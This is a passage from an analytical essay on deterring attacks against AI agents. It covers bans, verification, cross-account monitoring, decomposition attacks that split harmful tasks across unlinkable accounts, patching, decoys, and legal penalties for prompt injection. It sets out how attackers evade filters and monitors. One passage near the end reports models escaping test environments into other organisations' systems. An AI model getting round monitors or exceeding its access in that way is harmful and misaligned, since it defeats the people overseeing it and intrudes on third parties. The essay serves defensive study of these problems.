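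Kirk recommends passkeys, which let people log in with a key stored on a device instead of a password, and reports that Okta has not yet seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks. This is modest evidence, because fraudsters have had little reason to work around passkeys if few services require them at sign-up, and Okta has a commercial interest in stronger logins.

A document check can enforce a ban only if the company recognises the banned person when they return, so it must keep some record of that person for as long as the ban lasts. According to Diffchecker's copy of the page, an outside company called Persona holds the IDs and selfies and must delete them within limits that Anthropic sets. Deleting them sooner protects users in a data breach, but makes it easier for a banned person to return unless the company keeps a less revealing record instead.

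Some people will stop using a chatbot rather than show it a passport. South Korea required commenters on large websites to verify their real names until its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012. The rule reduced participation more clearly than it improved the discussion. People who ask a chatbot about an illness or an abusive partner have at least as much reason to want anonymity as those commenters did.

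A service can, in principle, limit people to one account without learning who they are. Friedman and Resnick proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks a person's real identity and then signs a pseudonym without seeing it, as if signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary knows that the person has used up their one pseudonym but not which one it is, and the service sees only the pseudonym. In their model, this restores full cooperation and makes dues unnecessary. Ford and Strauss suggested handing out pseudonyms at in-person gatherings, because nobody can be in two places at once.

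Both schemes depend on people not selling their identifiers. Friedman and Resnick's scheme also needs an intermediary that everyone trusts to issue only one identifier per person, so it again requires Douceur's central authority.

### Vetted access

Another approach is to check only the people who want something dangerous. Anthropic runs verification programmes through which cybersecurity and life sciences professionals can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Everyone else gets the ordinary service, which may block requests in those fields.

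Exclusion is a greater loss under this arrangement because a researcher who gained access through an employer could lose both that access and some professional standing, and couldn't replace either for 26 cents. The company can also keep strict filters on ordinary accounts with less harm to legitimate work, since professionals who need more access can get it through this arrangement. Honest people without institutional backing, such as students and hobbyists, lose out.

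Vetting also creates a more valuable target. Anthropic said in its February 2026 disclosure that attackers most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and that it had strengthened its checks on these routes. Companies are inclined to offer these same groups easier or cheaper access. Vetting also doesn't penalise failed jailbreaks on ordinary accounts, so an attacker who doesn't expect to pass the check can keep trying there.

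### The cost of wrongful bans

A ban can hurt an honest user far more than an attacker. Anthropic's policy prohibits using another account to get around a ban. An honest person who obeys this loses all access to Claude, while an attacker who ignores it can open a new account for the price of a phone verification code.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 0.4% of the total. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because fewer than 4% of banned users appealed. It is almost certainly lower than 1.2 million, which is the estimate if uncontested bans were wrong as often as contested ones, because people who think they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than operators who can replace an account in a minute. Appeals can also uphold wrongful bans or overturn correct ones. But the success rate of appeals rose from 3% to 11% while bans increased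 eightfold, which suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts.

Wrongful bans do more harm when identities are harder to replace. Losing a disposable account by mistake is annoying, but someone wrongly banned under a once-in-a-lifetime identifier may never get back in. If one AI company's models are built into the tools of a whole profession, a permanent ban could put a person out of work. A service that relies on hard-to-replace identities therefore needs better evidence before it bans anyone, and a quick appeal to a human afterwards.

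Under Anthropic's policy, running into an automatic block does not by itself mean that a user has broken the rules. This is a sensible protection for people whose innocent questions resemble dangerous ones, but it also lets an attacker run into some blocks without penalty. Throttling is a gentler response to doubtful cases than a ban, since it slows a wrongly suspected user down instead of shutting them out. A script that has to wait an hour between attempts loses much of its advantage until its owner gets more accounts.

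### Attackers who never open an account

An attacker who uses prompt injection may not need an account with the AI service. The service receives its requests from the agent's honest owner, so a rate limit or ban would penalize the victim rather than the attacker.

An attacker may be able to make many attempts with a single post. If 10,000 shopping agents read the same product review and each has a one in a thousand chance of obeying the instructions hidden in it, the attack will succeed ten times on average. The attacker might need only one fake account on the review site. The site could delete the review and ban the account, but it has less to lose from the attack than the agents' owners do.

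An agent's owner can still tell the agent to ignore certain senders or websites. This works reasonably well against an obscure site that exists only to host an attack, although its operator can set up another. It works badly when the attack is in one review on a page with thousands of honest ones, because the agent would have to ignore them all.

Limiting what the agent does is more useful here. A shop could let its agent pay out at most $500 a day without a person's approval, whoever is asking and wherever the instructions came from. The attacker would still lose nothing by failing, but could get at most $500 before someone at the shop takes a look. On busy days, some honest customers would have to wait for their refunds.

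## Who learns more from a failed attempt, the attacker or the defender?

When the agent refuses a refund, the customer learns that one wording doesn't work. The shop could learn that someone is trying to get money they aren't owed, and how. If the shop acts on that information, the next attempt is less likely to succeed, but if it doesn't, only the customer gets better with practice.

Many defences make no use of the attempts they block. A typical filter judges each request by itself. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested filters of this kind on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model. Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 26% to 3%. But an automated attacker that rewrote its requests after each refusal succeeded about 98% of the time with or without the filter. Against a second attacker of this kind, the filter cut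 the success rate from 50% to 40%.

Attackers can improve with very little feedback. The UK institute's automated search, which Davies and colleagues describe, relied only on whether the filter had blocked each query.

### Patterns that no single request reveals

Batch-level monitoring means looking for attacks in the pattern of many requests instead of judging each one alone. It works because an honest user and an attacker may look alike on one request but seldom do over twenty. Suppose a filter flags 1% of an honest user's requests and half of an attacker's. If the service bans people after a single flag, it will ban 18% of honest users within 20 requests. If it waits for five flags in 20 requests, it will still ban more than 99% of attackers who send that many, but only about one honest user in 700,000.

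That last figure is too optimistic, because some legitimate users are wrongly flagged more often than others. A virologist may trigger a biology filter every day. The rule also lets an attacker make several attempts before being banned. But if each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has only about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once.

Davies and colleagues recommend batch-level monitoring because they found their own attack hard to stop by judging exchanges one at a time, but their search raised a large number of flags. They expect that an ordinary account with so many flags would have lost access. If half of the 660,000 queries in one of their searches had raised a flag, and the company had closed each account after five flags, the search would have used up 66,000 accounts. At 26 cents for a US phone code, these accounts would have cost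 about $17,000, compared with $330 for the queries.

Counting flags by account makes the search harder, but the attacker can continue it from new accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks across accounts. It scores each request for suspiciousness, as an ordinary filter does, and then groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reviews the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to an attack. This second check is rare, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

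Brown and colleagues cite a precedent from 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets and disguised the operation as small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Brown and colleagues tested their monitor by hiding attacks in simulated traffic, with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. It caught 85% of the attacks while refusing something in 4.3% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor disrupted 9% of them to catch as many attacks. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. This is a clear improvement, but 4.3% is still a high rate of false blocks. Attacks are probably much rarer than one in 100 in real traffic, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. A company might prefer that a person review the flagged groups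 before it refuses anyone.

Six testers who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it, launching more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same attack after switching IDs. The monitor flagged the next harmful request more often when more related material had built up in other sessions.

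An improved attempt usually resembles the failed one it came from, so monitoring can link the two even across accounts that have nothing else in common. The attacker can avoid this by starting afresh each time, but then loses much of what the failures taught them. Monitoring of this kind lowers p for later attempts and makes it harder to produce an attempt that looks new, but it does little about the first few attempts.

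### When the service can't link the attacker's accounts

The trail is useful only if attack requests resemble one another more than they resemble honest ones. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University, August 2026) examines a case in which they don't. An attacker can complete some harmful tasks by sending several requests from accounts that the service can't link, then combining the answers elsewhere. Each request is acceptable by itself, and honest users make it too.

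Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of such a task. The accounts may belong to one person, or to three strangers who will never share the answers. Only the first case is an attack, but the service receives exactly the same requests in both, so any rule it follows must treat them the same way.

Now suppose that each piece gets through with probability r per try, and that the attacker can make R tries for each. By the usual formula for repeated tries, the chance of getting a particular piece is 1 − (1 − r)^R. The chance of getting them all is the product of these terms, one for each piece. For a task that needs four pieces, each with a 20% chance per try, the results are:

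| Tries allowed per piece | Chance of getting a given piece | Chance of getting all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 63% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% |

As R grows, each term approaches 1, and so does the product. The attacker keeps every piece that gets through, so the task takes about 20 requests on average. If all four pieces had to get through in the same round, it would take an average of 625 rounds.

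The defender can avoid this result by making r zero for at least one necessary piece, however the attacker presents the request. But if honest requests for that piece look the same as the attacker's, the defender has to refuse those too.

The attacker also learns faster than the defender. The attacker can try different ways of presenting a request, note which ones get through, and settle on the best. The defender learns less from blocking a request because it can't tell whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user.

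#### The experiments

Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that commercial models refuse when asked directly. The tasks need 365 pieces in total, and the researchers gathered 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They considered a defence usable if it blocked at most 1% of these harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated everyday ones. They compared ten policies, including one with no defence and one with the unrealistic advantage of knowing exactly which piece each request would provide.

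No policy that stayed within both caps reliably lowered the attacker's success. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, every usable policy let at least 99% of attacks succeed when the attacker had one try per piece, and every attack succeed with two. On more familiar tasks, the best usable policy still let 97.6% succeed on the first try. The policy with perfect knowledge of the pieces could stop every attack, but only by blocking at least 22% of the matched harmless requests.

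In a setting that favoured the defenders, one defence stopped every attack on the first try and another stopped about 91%. With one retry, about 99% of attacks succeeded against each.

To measure the value of feedback, Sun and colleagues simulated 3,072 combinations of conditions. An attacker who always presented requests in the same way had a median success rate of 47.2%. An attacker who used a standard learning algorithm, based only on whether their own requests were allowed or blocked, had a rate of 99.4%. Knowing the true odds in advance could have raised that to 99.8%, so this feedback was nearly as useful as full knowledge.

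#### What the result depends on

The retry formula assumes that every try is independent and has the same odds, so it does not describe a service that refuses a particular piece every time. Sun and colleagues also calculated how well an ideal defender could do by consistently refusing chosen pieces. In the most favourable arrangement, where honest users keep recognisable accounts and the attacker uses new ones, this defender can stop every one-try attack within the 1% cap. With two tries per piece, 37% of attacks succeed, and with 16 tries, 92% do.

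This decline comes partly from how false blocks are counted. An honest user who tries 16 times and is refused each time uses up 16 times as much of the defender's allowance for false blocks as a user refused once. If all 16 refusals counted as one false block, retries would make no difference to the ideal defender. For a person who needed the answer, one lasting refusal probably describes the harm better, so the pessimistic numbers for this defender seem less worrying than they first appear. Changing the count doesn't help the practical defences, which the attacker beat by trying again.

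The result also requires attack requests to look like honest ones in everything the service can observe. Repeated refund claims name the same order, and someone searching for a universal jailbreak sends many requests that few honest people would send. The theorem therefore doesn't show that monitoring fails in either case.

The choice of caps also matters. If only one honest request in a thousand asks for one of the sensitive pieces, blocking 22% of those would refuse about 0.02% of all honest requests. A company might accept that to prevent something as serious as help with a weapon, if it could recognise the pieces reliably. The refusals would fall mainly on people with a professional reason to ask. Sun and colleagues' practical defences don't offer this trade-off on unfamiliar tasks. Even with the cap on matched requests raised to 10%, the best usable defence let 99% of attacks through.

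Sun and colleagues included an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor, but it blocked nothing at the setting they chose to stay within the caps. This is consistent with the earlier success because Brown and colleagues tolerated more false blocks. They also hid their attacks among general programming and web conversations, which are easier to tell apart from an attack than harmless requests for the same pieces. Sun and colleagues also used a very small model to judge suspicious groups. Their matched requests were mostly written by AI models, and nobody outside an AI company knows how often real users make similar requests.

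#### What would restore defence

According to Sun and colleagues, a defender needs something beyond the requests themselves, and reliable linkage is one possibility. A reference policy with access to information about which answers would reach the same party stopped every attack without blocking any harmless requests.

Another option is to make new identities or retries expensive. In the four-piece example, a charge of $1 per request would bring the average cost of the task to $20. Learning would also cost money. In one of the experiments, the attacker observed 2,048 decisions before settling on a strategy, which would have cost about $530 if each decision had required a new account with a US phone code. That could deter an attacker when the prize is small, but not when it is $10,000.

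A defender can also control how people use the answers, for example by restricting an agent's tools or running its code only in a closed environment. A refund agent already has some of this protection, because the money can move only through the shop's own payment system. Information from a chatbot is harder to control after a user has read it.

### Turning observed attacks into patches

A defender who can't tell which blocked requests were attacks may still recognise a successful attack afterwards. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed blocking each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appears instead of trying to build a perfect defence in advance. They took one example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write up to 1,000 similar ones per kind, and retrained a filter on the results. Success rates fell more than 240-fold for the observed kinds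 and more than 15-fold for new variants, while the filter refused only slightly more harmless requests. The protected models, including GPT-4o, are now old, but later systems have taken up the idea.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates the filter it sells to businesses. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, and software then generates training data, retrains the filter and tests it. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception, an attack in a language with little training data, went to the human team after two failed rounds.

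The improvement could be large. Before one update, the filter caught 43% of harmful requests for help with gambling and wrongly blocked 18% of harmless ones on the subject. After it, the filter caught 99% and wrongly blocked 1.5%. But these tests covered a known threat, not attackers who changed their methods in response.

Le and colleagues tested their system against attackers that learned from failed attempts. After each conversation, a language model checks whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, the system writes a rule describing what to look for and how to respond, then gives the agent the relevant rules in later conversations. The success rate fell from 98% to 18% for the more effective automated attacker and from 50% to 8% for the other. In a separate run of 100 harmful goals, the few attacks that still worked needed a median of 11.5 attempts instead of three. The system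 therefore made attacks less likely to succeed and increased the effort behind each success.

The attacker can learn from every failed attempt, but all three methods learn mainly from attacks that have worked. Le and colleagues' system stores nothing from requests that the agent refused, and the earliest attacks on it succeeded because it had no rules yet. Peng and colleagues assume that somebody will notice a successful jailbreak afterwards. An attacker who fails a thousand times in a row may therefore face exactly the same filter on the next attempt.

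Patching does little to deter an attacker who needs to succeed only once, because the customer who gets a $10,000 payment has the money before the shop learns how. It is a better deterrent when the attacker profits from repeated use, because it reduces V, the value of the prize. Suppose a jailbreak costs $278 to find, as it did on average for Gemini 3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's random search, and earns its owner $10 an hour until someone patches it. The search is profitable if the jailbreak lasts more than about 28 hours. It would be profitable against a company that took 40 to 90 hours to respond, but not against one that took 16 to 24.

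However, the time to patch is counted from when the company confirms the problem, and an attacker who uses a jailbreak sparingly could go unnoticed for weeks. Sangfor's system also needs its 30 examples first, but Peng and colleagues' results suggest that one can be enough, at least for the jailbreaks of 2024.

If automatic patching turns every apparent attack into a rule, somebody could stage attacks that resemble honest requests and get the honest ones blocked. Ming and colleagues kept a human check at the start of each update to make this kind of poisoning harder. Even without sabotage, rules learned from attacks made the agent refuse about 5% of harmless tasks in one of Le and colleagues' tests, up from none. Some legitimate tasks involved steps that looked harmful in isolation, and when the system kept learning from them, it wrote rules that blocked similar legitimate work.

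### Exploits that lose their value once seen

A patch also disables a jailbreak that the attacker worked to develop. Publishing an attacker's code has the same effect, and Nye likens it to forced disarmament. Opening new accounts doesn't make the jailbreak work again.

The sooner a company patches a jailbreak, the fewer uses the attacker can spread its cost over. A $278 jailbreak costs about $6 per use if it survives 50 uses before the company notices and patches it, but about $56 per use if it survives only five. Better detection therefore raises c even if the company never bans anyone.

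Losing a jailbreak to a patch hurts an attacker more when the jailbreak is hard to replace. FAR.AI's random search found jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at $58 each, so losing one would be a minor nuisance. The people who spent 3,700 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's filters found only one fully universal jailbreak, which would take a long time to replace. The threat of a patch therefore adds most to a defence that is already strong. An attacker with a scarce jailbreak has reason to use it as little as possible and save it for a valuable target, which protects ordinary targets better than important ones.

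An AI company can patch a jailbreak for all users of a model on its own servers at once, while a software maker usually has to wait for customers to install an update. The company can't do this for a model whose weights people have downloaded, because the old copies stay unchanged. Sharing the jailbreak privately with other developers would make the attacker lose it on other services too. Publishing it could have the same effect, but would also let anyone else use it on those services until they patched it.

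### Leaving the attacker unsure what worked

An attacker who receives a clear refusal learns that the attempt failed. In *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026), Soosahabi and Namsani, researchers at the testing company Keysight, propose returning a decoy instead. When a filter detects an attack, the system gives a safe but useless reply that looks like compliance.

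Automated attacks usually rely on another model to judge which attempts have worked. With ordinary refusals this is easy, and the attacker's chance of eventual success approaches 1 as the attempts accumulate. Decoys fill the attacker's list of apparent successes with false ones. Let m be the share of attacks that the filter misses and g the chance that the attacker's judge accepts a decoy. If every undetected attack works and the judge recognises all real successes, the share of apparent successes that are real is

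m / (m + g(1 − m))

If a filter misses 1% of attacks and a judge accepts 70% of decoys, only about one in 70 apparent successes is real. An attacker who can check ten of them by hand has a 13% chance of finding a real one, however many attempts the software makes. If each check takes $5 worth of an expert's time, a real success costs about $350 in checking alone, compared with $5 without decoys.

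The filter still misses the same 1% of attacks, so p is strictly speaking unchanged. The decoys raise c by making it harder for the attacker to find out what worked. An attacker prepared to check everything will eventually succeed, but a person will have to spend time on checks that software used to do with almost no effort.

Soosahabi and Namsani tested decoys against three published attack programs, using two target models and 50 harmful goals. When the system only blocked detected attacks, between 6% and 20% of goals ended in a confirmed success. With decoys, this fell to between zero and 2%. One program stopped after about seven attempts on average instead of about 36, because its judge had classified a decoy as a success.

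Both targets were weak: an old model called Vicuna and a small model with its refusals deliberately removed. An attacker who expects decoys can use a stricter judge, but it also rejects more of the real successes. Several of the judges that Soosahabi and Namsani tested accepted more than 70% of the decoys, and even the most resistant accepted 43%. More capable models would presumably be harder to fool.

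Decoys work badly when the attacker can easily check the result, as with a refund or stolen login details. They work best for protecting dangerous technical instructions, which are hard to verify and among the things companies most want to keep from attackers. The decoy should be useless rather than subtly wrong, since a false recipe could injure whoever follows it or people nearby.

People who believe a system uses decoys might be discouraged from attacking it at all. If they expect most apparent successes to be fake, each one is worth less to them. Soosahabi and Namsani point to earlier research in which belief in deception deterred attackers on computer networks, but they leave testing this with people attacking AI systems to future work. A company could try to get some of this effect by announcing decoys but using few, although attackers would probably discover how rare they were.

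The filter's mistakes would harm honest users. A nurse whose question about a drug overdose is wrongly refused can look elsewhere at once. If the system instead returns a decoy, a plausible but useless answer, the nurse may lose time before realising it and may not trust the next answer. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study these effects, and they accept that a chatbot may sometimes need to refuse openly. Decoys seem easier to justify after a long series of flagged attempts than after one odd question.

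## Can the law punish failed attempts so that the agent need not?

A court can take an attacker's savings, professional licence or years of freedom, which are much harder to replace than a shop account that the attacker may be able to buy again for a few cents. Most legal systems also punish failed attempts at crime, such as shooting at someone and missing, or reaching into an empty pocket to steal. If the law treated failed attacks on AI agents the same way, an agent that never retaliates could still benefit from deterrence because the state would punish attackers.

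### The economics of punishing failure

Shavell's *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (1990) makes the economic case for punishing attempts. Would-be offenders compare what they hope to gain with the expected sanction, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Raising the penalty can increase the expected sanction only so far, because a fine can't take more than a person owns, and if minor crimes carry the heaviest penalties, offenders have no reason to avoid worse ones. Punishing failed attempts increases it by raising the chance of a penalty. This costs little extra, because police looking for people who have done harm will come across some who only tried.

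Let L, the attacker's loss in the earlier model, now be a penalty from a court. If the court punishes only successes, and catches a share s of them, trying pays when

p(V − sL) > c

Suppose the prize is $10,000, the attacker owns $50,000, and the court takes all $50,000 after one in every ten successes. The expected penalty for a success is $5,000, so a success is still worth $5,000 on average. Better defences lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but this reduces the expected gain and the expected penalty per attempt in the same proportion. If attempts are free, the attacker therefore still profits on average from trying again, however small p is.

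If the court also punishes a share f of failures, trying pays when

p(V − sL) > c + (1 − p)fL

With p at one in a thousand, the attack stops being worthwhile once the court punishes about one failure in 10,000. An attacker makes about a thousand attempts per success, so they have roughly a one in ten chance of being punished before succeeding. If better defences cut p to one in a million, punishing one failure in ten million would be enough. The overall chance of punishment would still have to be about one in ten, but there would be a thousand times as many failed attempts for the police to notice.

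Relying on the law to deter repeated attempts assumes that each failure carries a separate risk. A court would probably treat a thousand refund requests as one course of conduct and pass one sentence, so a customer who has already made 500 may have little more to lose. Shavell responds to a similar worry by proposing to punish a repeated attempt more heavily than a first one. That requires a reliable count of the attempts, which the shop would have to provide.

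### Objections to punishing harmless failures

A penalty for failing can deter people who doubt that they will succeed and would take the risk only if failure carried no penalty. *Punishing Attempts*, part of a criminal law text, credits the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart with showing that it is therefore a fallacy to object that criminals expect to succeed and so ignore such penalties. An attacker who plans a thousand attempts and expects nearly all of them to fail is an extreme example of someone who doubts success.

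US law also punishes people whose attempts hurt nobody and never could have, though this may seem unfair. *Attempting the Impossible* (2002) describes the point as settled. A customer who lies to a refund agent would be in this position if the payment system rejected every false claim. Punishment makes sense if the same lie would work at another shop, but less sense if the method works nowhere, as when someone sticks pins in a doll to kill an enemy.

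Mistakes are a harder problem because a failed manipulation, unlike a theft, leaves no money missing. A court has to work out what the sender wanted from the messages alone, and honest customers also repeat themselves, misremember things and get angry. Lighter penalties for attempts limit the damage from these mistakes. California, for example, generally sets the prison term for an attempt at half the term for the completed crime.

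### Fines for hidden prompts in Brazil

Brazilian courts have already punished failed prompt injections. Bush and Gray report in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that in May 2026 a labour court in the state of Pará fined two lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500) for hiding text in a petition that told an AI system to contest it only superficially. The court's AI tool, Galileu, detected the text and blocked it. The court held that the lawyers broke their duty of good faith by inserting the command, "regardless of whether it achieved its result".

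The fine was a tenth of the sum in dispute. If the court caught every failure and the lawyers stood to gain the whole sum, such a fine would deter only those who thought the trick had less than a 1 in 11 chance of working. Lawyers usually get only a share of what their client wins, so the fine is a stronger deterrent than this suggests. The court also referred the two lawyers to the bar association, and such a referral can threaten their careers.

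More cases followed. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that in June the bar association in Rondônia suspended a lawyer under investigation for prompt injection without waiting for formal notice from the court. The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) records another failed attempt, in Bahia, that ended in fines. Macia's *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (2026) reports that in September two Supreme Court justices voted to fine a lawyer who had admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish". Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports a fine of only R$5,000 from the same court. The later cases don't prove that the first fine failed to deter, since some of the lawyers may have filed their documents before it,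 and courts had started looking for hidden text.

These were disciplinary and procedural penalties rather than criminal convictions, and the conditions were unusually favourable to punishment. Lawyers sign their filings and need a licence to work. Hidden instructions are also good evidence of intent. A technical note from CIJMG (2026), a policy centre of the Minas Gerais courts, calls the practice inherently deliberate. By contrast, a customer who sends a refund agent strange messages from a new account may be anonymous, and there are many possible innocent explanations for the messages.

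### Failed attempts under hacking laws

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. It also covers attempts, with the same maximum penalties as completed offences. But an attempt is a crime only if the attacker was trying to do something the law forbids, so it matters whether talking a model into something counts as unauthorised access.

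The CFAA doesn't explain what "without authorization" means, and courts have disagreed about it, as EFF complains in *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether the gates to a part of the computer are "up or down" for that user. Kilovaty argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) that a jailbreak deliberately gets past such a gate. He compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form to reach restricted data. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the opposite view, that a user who rephrases a question until the model answers has bypassed no password or real code restriction.

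The second view seems closer to *Van Buren* when a user only gets a chatbot to write something its developer dislikes, because the user was allowed to talk to it. Kilovaty's view is stronger when a user persuades an agent to open another customer's records, since those were off limits however the user asked. Kilovaty also discusses legal scholar Orin Kerr's test, which distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump". A filter that stops all but one attempt in a million looks more like a barrier than one that misses one in ten, but nobody knows where a court would draw the line.

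Prompt injection may be harder to prosecute. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, points out that the attacker never enters the system and the agent that reads the hidden text has valid access, so nobody gains unauthorized access. Another part of the CFAA covers sending code or commands that cause damage, but it is unclear whether ordinary sentences qualify.

US courts have had few chances to decide. The medical AI company OpenEvidence sued three rivals in 2025, accusing them of extracting confidential information from its system. It settled one suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025), and dropped another after the rival in that suit was bought by one of the other defendants. Bush and Gray report that the third is on hold for mediation.

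British law covers failed attempts more directly. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform "any function" with intent to secure access that the person knows is unauthorised, even if they never get in. A failed attempt to extract another customer's records from an agent could therefore be a complete offence, since sending a message makes the shop's computer do something. Whether jailbreaking an agent counts as seeking unauthorised access is as debatable as it is in the United States.

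Fraud law fits attacks on the refund agent better than hacking law does. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that US wire fraud charges could cover many AI attacks that cause financial loss, even where the CFAA doesn't apply. Wire fraud requires a scheme to defraud, but the scheme need not succeed. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 similarly covers a dishonest false statement made for gain, including one made to a machine, even if nobody pays. A customer who invents a broken parcel may therefore have committed a crime even if the agent refuses the refund, though asking repeatedly without lying probably isn't a crime.

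### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has sued a group that it accuses of selling access to AI services with the safeguards bypassed. In July 2024, it discovered that someone was generating illicit content with its customers' API keys, the codes that let software use a paid service. Thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*.

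In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Its claims included violations of the CFAA and of copyright and racketeering laws. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network that the company calls Storm-2139. Creators built tools for misusing generative AI, providers adapted and sold them, and users made images with them, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

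Microsoft cut off the stolen access and asked the court for permission to seize a website central to the operation, partly to identify the people behind it, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. The first filing led to more information, and in February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name Arian Yadegarnia, Ricky Yuen, Alan Krysiak and Phát Phùng Tấn, along with other defendants it had not yet identified. Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* places the named developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These are still allegations, and there seems to be no published final judgment.

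The suit shows that a company can start a case without knowing whom it is suing. It is little guide to attacks that use only persuasion, because the group allegedly used stolen keys, or to failed attempts, because the attacks in the suit worked. Even with its own Digital Crimes Unit, the company took about seven months after discovering the misuse to name anyone, and a shop with a refund agent would find it difficult to do the same.

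### Evidence and reporting

A court needs to know what the attacker wrote and when, what the agent replied, and which accounts were involved. Software outside the agent should log this, since an attacker who can steer the agent might otherwise get it to change the record. The shop may know only an account name, but a phone company or payment provider may know the attacker's identity, and a court can order them to disclose it. To make this possible, the shop has to keep logs for months, including the private conversations of honest customers.

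Clear refusals also help prosecutors prove the British offence, which requires the attacker to know that the access is unauthorised. Decoy answers make this knowledge harder to prove, because a defendant could argue that the system appeared to allow the access.

Reporting an attacker may lead to harm, but it isn't retaliation in the sense used here, because a court inflicts the harm rather than the shop, and only after examining the evidence and hearing the accused. The court's checks offer some protection if somebody attacks under a rival's name to get the rival into trouble. The distinction is weaker if the agent sends its accusation to someone likely to act without checking, such as the customer's employer. Threatening to report a customer unless they pay would be worse, and might be blackmail.

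People may still treat a report or lawsuit as an attack and retaliate. After the court unsealed Microsoft's filings, members of an online channel linked to the group posted personal information about the company's lawyers, according to Microsoft.

Police would also soon stop reading automatic reports of every flag, because most flags fall on honest users when attacks are rare. A person at the shop could review repeated or serious cases and report only those.

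### Attackers the law seldom reaches

A US judgment may be hard to enforce in three of the four countries in Microsoft's case. A government is even less likely to hand over hackers who work for it. For such attackers, L is close to zero unless they travel or keep money abroad.

Small sums are hardly worth a court case, even when the attacker lives nearby. In the example of the $50 refund, where each request has a one in 500 chance of success, a $1,000 fine would make trying unprofitable if it followed about one failure in 10,000. But 10,000 requests would yield about 20 undeserved refunds, worth $1,000 in total, and a court case would probably cost more than that. A prosecutor might still bring an occasional case as a warning, but most have more serious crimes to deal with. Bush and Gray cite a study that found hidden prompt injections, most of them inventing skills or experience, in about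 1% of nearly 200,000 résumés, and nobody is likely to take 2,000 job applicants to court.

When an attacker uses an AI agent, the person who told the agent to commit the crime is liable for it, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). That person is generally also liable for a bigger crime of the same kind if they foresaw that the agent might commit it. They may escape liability for an unrelated crime that they neither intended nor foresaw.

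In some cases nobody intended an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without direct human instruction. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the CFAA for what its agent did. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that Britain's basic hacking offence requires a person who intends unauthorised access, and apparently nobody did here. Civil liability for carelessness doesn't depend on intent, so it might give companies more reason to control their agents.

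### Keeping failure cheap for honest testers

Security testers look much like attackers, and those who tested Brown and colleagues' monitor launched thousands of attacks. A penalty for every failed attack would hurt them more than it would hurt most criminals, and they are easier to find because they publish their work under their own names.

*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that the CFAA has no exemption for research. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that the CFAA's severe penalties could discourage people from studying attacks on AI. Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Companies can offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban testers who follow published rules, and can pay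 bounties for the weaknesses testers report.

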